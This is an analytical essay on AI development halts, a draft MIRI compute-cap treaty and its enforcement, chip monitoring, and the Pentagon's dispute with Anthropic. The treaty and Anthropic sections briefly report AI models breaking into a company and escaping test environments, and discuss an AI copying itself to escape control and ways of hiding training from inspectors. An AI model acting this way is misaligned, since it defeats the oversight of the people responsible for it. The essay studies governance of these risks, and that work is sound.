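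Existing data centres would keep running, and a developer could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. How long this would help developers depends on what counts as "upgrading". If they could install newer chips in their old buildings, their computing power would keep growing until each site reached the limit of its power supply. If they couldn't, their equipment would age and the halt would restrict them more each year.

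Companies could also build abroad. The export ban is meant to prevent this, and without it a national halt might mostly move training to other countries. But factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, and the bill doesn't say whether the ban covers chips that never enter the United States. American export law can apply to foreign goods made with American technology, so officials might be able to close this gap, though they couldn't stop China from using chips it makes itself.

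Better algorithms would weaken the halt even if no chips moved. Suppose that each year a developer normally quadruples its computing power and better algorithms double what it can do with each chip. Its effective computing power would then multiply by 8 each year, or by 64 over two years. If the number and quality of its chips were frozen, better algorithms would still multiply it by 4 over two years, so the halt would slow progress a great deal without stopping it. The real effect is hard to predict, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms, but a shortage would also give them more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

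The last step depends on what people do with the time. Safety researchers need computing power too, and a developer short of chips might cut its safety tests before it cut its next training run. A halt also wouldn't make any existing model safer. (Limits on training itself would avoid some of these problems, though they would need their own means of enforcement.)

A national halt would probably reduce catastrophic risk somewhat if it lasted for years and the export ban worked. New York's order does almost nothing to reduce that risk, since a developer can train the same model in Virginia or Texas.

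### Power bills, water and jobs

*Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaints about utility bills, water supplies and noise. She didn't justify the order as protection against dangerous AI. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat who spoke for the federal bill in November, also emphasised energy costs and strain on the grid.

These complaints have a real basis. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80% of the new electricity demand it must meet (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). If the utility builds power stations and lines for these customers and spreads the cost over everyone, households pay for equipment they don't need. They may pay even more if a data centre closes early and leaves the equipment idle.

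But Congress could deal with this without stopping construction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broad infrastructure bill that would make AI companies and data centre developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed that data centres have their own power supply.

Neither measure would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because a data centre with its own solar farm and recycled cooling water could train a dangerous model as easily as any other. Likewise, a halt could protect a town's water supply without slowing AI.

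The two kinds of concern also lead to different conclusions about jobs. A halt might slow the automation of office work, but it would put construction workers out of a job straight away.

Voters who support a moratorium because of their electricity bills may lose interest once companies pay for their own power, even if the safety problem has become worse. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist quoted by Newsweek, distinguishes between a coalition that wants accountability and one that is willing to stop construction nationally.

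### What a halt would cost

The available cost estimates are rough. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the stalled projects at $10 billion. Bisnow covers commercial property, and many of its readers make money from construction. Even if the figure is right, it measures the projects' size rather than society's loss. If investors wanted an 8% annual return and all the projects went ahead a year late, the delay would cost them about $800 million. They would lose less if they could invest the money elsewhere during the delay, though New York would lose any projects that moved away for good.

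A national halt would cost much more, because companies couldn't respond by moving to another state and half-built sites would stand idle. Neither sponsor's announcement includes an estimate. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, cited an investment projection against Sanders's superintelligence bill, but that figure is a poor substitute because a halt would delay or redirect much of the investment rather than eliminate it. Hasan calls a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response", but Newsweek doesn't report a number from him.

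A shortage of computing power would also raise its price for hospitals, universities and small businesses, including those that use AI for harmless work. Part of what they paid would go to the companies that already own data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Chip makers would lose sales at home and in most foreign markets.

### An ordinary kind of law

American towns and counties often pause a type of building while they write rules for it. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to development around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. New York's order is close to this tradition because it is tied to an environmental review and covers every large data centre that isn't exempt. Hochul acted without a new law, but the legislature had already passed stricter rules.

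The federal bill is somewhat more unusual, since states and local governments normally control land use. It would also stop construction to get laws passed on other subjects, including how companies share their wealth. But an open-ended halt with conditions has some precedent. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983. The condition was still unmet decades later, which suggests that a data centre halt may not be brief.

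Even so, the bill breaks fewer norms than its severity suggests. Legislators would debate it openly, it names no company, and it gives officials no power to exempt favored companies. An administration would find the bill much harder to use against a particular critic than an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be.

The lack of exemptions also makes the bill blunt. It would stop a data centre for cancer research as well as one for training a model that could attack power grids.

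### Would a halt create bargaining power?

Some of the bill's critics want more public control over AI. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls the moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that local opposition to building is a tempting shortcut, and that the real task is to create democratic oversight of how AI develops. It also warns that moratoria would probably concentrate wealth further. For example, existing data centres could charge higher prices during a shortage.

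Supporters can reply that the halt is a means of getting that oversight. Companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, because they can keep building under the present rules. During a halt, every month without a law would cost them money, giving them a reason to accept rules they now oppose. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has used a similar argument as a threat. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported in July that he wanted either guardrails or a halt to construction. A credible threat might win concessions without any of the harm of an actual halt.

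The reply is reasonable, but the federal bill is poorly designed for bargaining. A company that paid for its own power, protected its neighbours and passed every safety test still couldn't build until Congress had acted on all the other conditions. Lobbying for repeal might be its cheapest option. According to Newsweek, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has proposed a statewide moratorium that would lift for individual projects if they didn't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret agreements. Each developer could then free its own project from the moratorium by meeting the conditions.

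New York's experience so far gives the bargaining argument only limited support. The legislature passed its permanent rules almost six weeks before the pause began, so it didn't need a pause to get enough votes. The pause could still help the state negotiate payments from developers. Hochul's order directs officials to consider making data centres pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool, and developers waiting for permits have good reason to cooperate.

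## A proposed treaty to cap AI training compute

If one country stopped data centre construction, developers could still train new models on existing chips and would have more reason to build abroad. A treaty capping training compute in every country that signed would avoid both problems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed, with 15 articles and a commentary on each.

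Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods. No government has adopted the draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

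The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries might join later. A technical body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. The treaty would have no end date, and the halt might last for decades while researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely.

### The thresholds

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
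| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Cluster must be in a registered, monitored facility |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

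The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Those laws add duties above their thresholds, whereas the treaty would forbid the training. It would also forbid repeating some past training runs, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep getting more capability out of each operation.

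Developers would have to submit their code and data before training a model in the monitored range. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. Without an exemption, a Chinese inspector could stop a company in Boston from training a medium-sized model, and an American inspector could do the same in Shanghai.

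The cluster limit makes the training limits easier to enforce. At optimistic speeds, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

### Tracking the chips

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners. Smaller clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

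Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips. To prevent stockpiling, the Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to confirm the operator's account. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

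The biggest sites would be easy to find, because a data centre with 100,000 chips uses as much power as a small city. Intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 are much harder to find. According to an appendix to the draft, this search is expected to take two years, which contradicts the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text.

### Limits on research

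A cap on operations would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, meaning open to monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

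Each country would set its own penalties for researchers who broke the rules, and the commentary warns that these may need to be severe. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring the people who matter most is feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could contribute a useful idea.

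These limits would restrict freedom more than the cap on training would, and in the United States they would also face a challenge under free-speech law.

### Inspections and penalties

A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers who exposed violations could get asylum abroad.

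The Executive Council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, making a country give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. It could still face an attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

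This system is weakest against the United States and China, where it matters most. The Council makes decisions by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. In practice, each would rely on its own spies and on threats against the other. Scher and colleagues expected this and included separate American and Chinese verification efforts. But a strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and that risk counts against the treaty's safety benefit.

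The power to attack is also the treaty's clearest break with accepted practice, because it could be used against countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues cite the right to self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but most international lawyers don't think this right covers a threat that may be years away. The amendment process would be unusual too, because it would require only the Council's agreement. The United States and China could therefore change every other member's obligations without giving them a vote.

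### A laboratory, a university group and a gamer

A frontier laboratory could keep selling access to its existing models but could not train their successors. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach the cap on training compute in less than three hours. It could still make small adjustments to old models and build narrow systems for particular jobs. Many of its researchers would have to change fields, and inspectors would work permanently in its data centres.

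A university group with eight H100s would not have to register them unless they were part of a larger cluster. It could train small models for about two weeks at a time without approval. If it bought two more eight-chip servers for the same building, it would have 24 chips and would have to register them. A group that used AI to read medical scans might otherwise notice little difference. A group working on more efficient ways to train language models might have to stop, however few chips it used, and its professor might have to drop the subject from lectures.

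The owner of a gaming computer would not have to register anything. A single H100 would need about 117 days to reach 10^22 operations, and a gaming card is several times slower. The owner could play games, run a downloaded model and fine-tune it as a hobby, but publishing a much better training method could still be illegal.

This exemption would last only as long as home computers remained too weak to train dangerous models. The technical body's director could lower the thresholds alone for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, hope that a halt could leave consumer computers alone, but think authorities may have to monitor them if training becomes cheap enough. They consider the technology for this monitoring immature but see no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers.

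### How much safety it would buy

If the major powers obeyed the treaty, it would delay more capable models much more reliably than a construction halt would. It would also slow research, giving safety researchers more time before the limits stopped working.

The treaty would do little about existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold in mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the treaty could focus on training. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic reported that AI had begun to speed up building its successors, and by then OpenAI's models had broken into another company. The treaty probably offers less protection now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it, unless negotiators add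 limits on how people run existing models.

Such limits would be far more intrusive. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few.

Unregistered chips are another weakness. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of American export controls. If the Chinese government hid a tenth of them from inspectors, it would have enough to reach 10^24 operations in several hours. Such a project would need electricity, engineers and a building. A government that hosted inspectors might therefore find it hard to hide for long, but the inspectors would have to detect it before training finished.

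### The study of compute caps

The case for restricting research rests partly on *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, asked how much computing power researchers had needed to invent the methods behind modern language models. If they had needed very large clusters, a cap on compute would slow the invention of new methods as well as the training of new models.

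The study identified 36 innovations used by the developers of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many of those experiments would have fitted under various caps.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if each researcher had been limited to eight H100 chips. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed a similar share. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a machine with less than a tenth of one H100's speed. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing them could require a lot of hardware.

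The treaty would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. The study therefore suggests that the treaty's cap on training would do little to stop new methods, and that stopping them would depend mostly on its limits on research.

This result has several limitations. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, so the real research took more compute than the study counted, and a cap might have slowed it more. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. The study also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and it excludes methods that companies keep secret.

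The trend may matter more than the average. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continued, a typical one in 2028 would take around 10^24 operations, and a cap would then restrict research much more. This assumes that researchers don't return to ideas that need less compute once the others become illegal.

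### Compute overhang

During a pause in training, factories may keep making chips, and researchers may keep improving their methods on small models. When the pause ends, developers can use the new chips and methods all at once, and AI abilities may jump. This stored-up potential is called compute overhang.

Suppose a pause lasts five years, the world's supply of AI computing power doubles every year, and better methods triple what each operation can achieve. The table shows how the size of the jump depends on what else the pause restricts.

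| What the pause restricts | Growth in effective computing power by the end |
|---|---|
| Training only | About 7,800 times |
| Training and growth in the chip supply | About 240 times |
| Training, growth in the chip supply, and research, so that methods take two years to triple | About 16 times |

The same growth would have happened without a pause, but developers would have trained a series of models along the way, and people could have learned from each model's failures before the next arrived. After a pause, a developer might go straight from a familiar model to one that no safety team had experience with. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a short pause that limits only training.

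The treaty addresses this by limiting research and allowing the Council to restrict chip production. Governments could also end the halt gradually, for example by raising the cap tenfold each year and testing the new models at each stage. But that would work only if the treaty held until then. If it collapsed during a crisis, each country would have a strong reason to use everything it had immediately.

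A country could also break the treaty quickly, because its chips would remain in use. If it expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips might extend this to a decade or more, because the country would have to rebuild its factories first. They decided against destroying them because people would lose the use of safe, existing AI.

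### Is the option to restrain AI disappearing?

Many people who would reject this treaty today might want something like it after a disaster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that by then it may be too late. It describes 15 developments that could take the option away and rates how hard each would be to undo.

Five developments are almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method or a new approach to AI. A government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of a top open model fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. The last two are the public release of a dangerous model's weights and the escape of an AI that can copy itself and survive without human help.

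Other obstacles are hard but possible to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to many small owners and society's growing dependence on AI. Political obstacles are often easier to reverse, because a government that refuses inspections this year could accept them next year.

Barnett therefore recommends preparing now without halting anything yet. Governments would record where AI chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and share information with rivals. They would also encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them.

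The argument is convincing about algorithms and leaked weights, where waiting clearly removes options. It is less helpful about timing. Barnett says governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, but the same reasoning would have applied five years ago and could still apply five years from now. Preparation also carries a risk, since a chip registry that makes a justified halt possible would also help a government cut off its critics. Still, the proposals are less burdensome than the treaty, and several would help enforce ordinary export controls.

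### What hardware checks can do today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the engineering literature and rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits by inspectors, power monitoring, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Possible soon | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that verifies a chip's rough location |
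| Needs years of research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least ready. Leading chip companies might take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counters, and chips with these counters would take another four years to become widespread.

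Existing tools work reasonably well when the owner cooperates. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the work. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and they could not withstand tampering by a government.

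The draft treaty would begin with inspectors on site, which makes it less dependent on future technology. They could confirm that a data centre was switched off, or that its chips had only slow connections. It would be harder to prove that nobody was training a banned model in a busy data centre that was running normally. If the checks failed, the treaty's fallback would be to turn off chips that hospitals and businesses were using.

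Monitoring individual sites may also become less effective. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

Congress is considering a much milder form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to use some way to detect whether the chips had gone to a forbidden country. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that staff from Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately that they could do it (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

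In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the March version lets officials choose "periodic" inspections, which owners might be able to predict and prepare for. Even a reliable location check would show a treaty's inspectors only where a chip was, and they would also need to know what it was doing.

### Would the treaty entrench authoritarian rule?

David Johnston, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks strict control of computing power could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever ran such a system would hold enormous power, because the controls would be severe and the chips are so important, and that a leader could use this power to stay in office permanently. This is especially dangerous while many democracies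 are weakening, and the resulting society might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

The argument depends on Johnston's claim that there is probably no way to detect dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting the privacy of the many people who use them legitimately. Johnston reached this conclusion after months of searching for a method. Johnston still accepts some export controls and identity checks on cloud customers, but thinks that stricter controls carry more risk.

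Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* on their book's website. They argue that governments already regulate many things and ban some technologies, including chemical weapons, so one more ban would add very little to state power. They also note that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban wouldn't have to intrude on ordinary people, because frontier AI currently needs so many specialised chips. It would also stop governments from building superintelligence themselves.

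Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty would also reduce the risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They admit that officials could abuse the monitoring and suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards.

Yudkowsky and Soares are persuasive about the treaty's first few years. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so someone who used a chatbot or rented a little computing power might never meet an inspector. Slowing the connections between chips can prevent training without revealing what users type, so Johnston's claim that strict controls would intrude on everyone seems too strong for this draft treaty.

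The draft treaty goes further than "one more ban" suggests. Inspectors could see training data that included health records, and officials could interview scientists and follow their careers. The Executive Council might eventually be able to switch off chips remotely, which would give it great power over any country or company that depended on them. Barnett and colleagues, who all helped write the treaty, acknowledge that such measures would mean a "significant expansion" of governments' authority over AI.

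Much of the disagreement is about how long the thresholds would work. Inspectors could keep watching only large data centres if the research limits succeeded, but if training kept needing less hardware, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and the treaty would start to resemble the regime Johnston fears. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that laptops might be powerful enough for meaningful AI development in about ten years if research continues. Their promise of a mild ban therefore depends on the research limits, which are the most controversial part of the treaty.

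Neither side estimates the chance of permanent tyranny, so readers can't tell which danger is greater. Scher and colleagues also compare the treaty only with an uncontrolled race, but governments could reduce the power of AI companies in other ways, such as through the audits in the FRONTIER Act. The risk of abuse would also vary between countries. An independent court might stop an American official from using chip inspections to harass a newspaper, while a Chinese newspaper would have little protection.

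### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters of chip controls often compare them to uranium controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and few people consider this oppressive.

The comparison with nuclear arms control works well for the supply chain. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips come from a few large, expensive plants that are very hard to hide. The comparison also supports the idea that rivals can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms treaties.

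It works less well for the chips' users. Johnston points out that large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the power station and ignore the millions of people who use its electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity. The same chip can forecast the weather, write software or train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to examine how people use it.

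Physics fixes the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb, but the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. People can also copy an AI model and send it over the internet, which they can't do with a bomb. Nuclear inspection standards can therefore stay useful for decades, while AI inspectors might have to tighten theirs constantly.

Enforcement would also be different. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Even with almost universal membership, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it might not survive even one superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear treaty it is modeled on.

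### The objections of 2023

Some of these arguments predate the proposed treaty. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, replied for Brookings in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. He doubted that the US government had the legal power to impose a pause, expected developers in other countries to carry on, and warned that society would lose the benefits of better AI.

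That September Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable models, so a pause would slow their work too. Chips and methods would accumulate during the pause, and capabilities would jump when it ended. Belrose also argued that a national pause would move research to less careful countries, and that a lasting global one might require an authoritarian world government. Belrose was fairly optimistic that developers could understand and control their models.

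The warning about overhang has held up, and much of the draft treaty is designed around it. Villasenor's legal point has held up too. Members of Congress are now proposing new laws to restrict AI development, which suggests that they don't think existing law is enough. The loss of benefits from delayed models remains a strong objection, though the size of that loss depends on how much good the models would have done.

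Belrose's argument about learning from capable models was right about 2023, but it is weaker against a pause today for the reasons Amodei gives. The optimism about control has held up poorly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to keep their models inside test environments, although neither failure caused a catastrophe.

Foreign competition remains a strong objection to a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A treaty would solve this problem only if China signed and obeyed it.

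The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The treaty proposal is to begin with a joint declaration of this kind and add information-sharing and then binding limits later. The talks fit the start of that plan, but they are still very far from letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

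In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The draft treaty might leave China in that position, because it would let American companies keep running their existing models while forbidding Chinese companies to train better ones. China would probably demand access to the American models or some other concession before signing.

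## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

A compute treaty would need years of negotiation and new laws, but in 2026 the US government twice restricted one AI company, Anthropic, using existing laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, its AI model. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of the company's newest models.

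### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses that its commercial terms did not, such as offensive hacking, but banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a human decision.

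In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might legally buy records of people's movements and purchases, and AI could combine them into a profile of every citizen.

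On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

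Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Two laws about sabotage

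The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The older law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Congress passed it because global supply chains had left those systems open to attack. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took the other designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth to a trial judge in California, so two courts judged much the same conduct.

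Congress wrote neither law with AI companies in mind. The older one defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person". Neither law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as the government later conceded in court.

### The government's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic, set out the official reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations and had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In a later statement to the court, he said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

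These complaints rest on a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that a tool will do what the plan requires. If every supplier set its own rules, the armed forces might have to follow a dozen private codes of ethics. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) makes a similar point about restrictions that could interfere with essential operations.

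The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its clause and to buy from another company if one refuses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it isn't a good reason for a defence contractor's accountants to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. If the law on AI surveillance is out of date, Congress is better placed than Anthropic to fix it, since a rival can accept the clause that Anthropic refused.

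### What happened to the company and its customers

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one business partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that contractors faced frozen partnerships and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude.

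Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, including 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence-related customers. This forecast comes from an interested party and was never tested, because Judge Rita Lin in California suspended most of the measures on 26 March. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

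### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that:

- the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment
- the company had no chance to answer the evidence before the penalties took effect, which violated its right to due process
- a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" planning sabotage
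- Hegseth had skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered

The technical evidence strongly favored Anthropic. The company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government then dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, which the government had based largely on the company's statements to the press.

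The timing also counted against the government, because it did not fit a sincere belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the risk assessment the following Monday. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's Mythos model.

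Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court ruling

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It also allowed Hegseth to exclude the company immediately on grounds of urgency.

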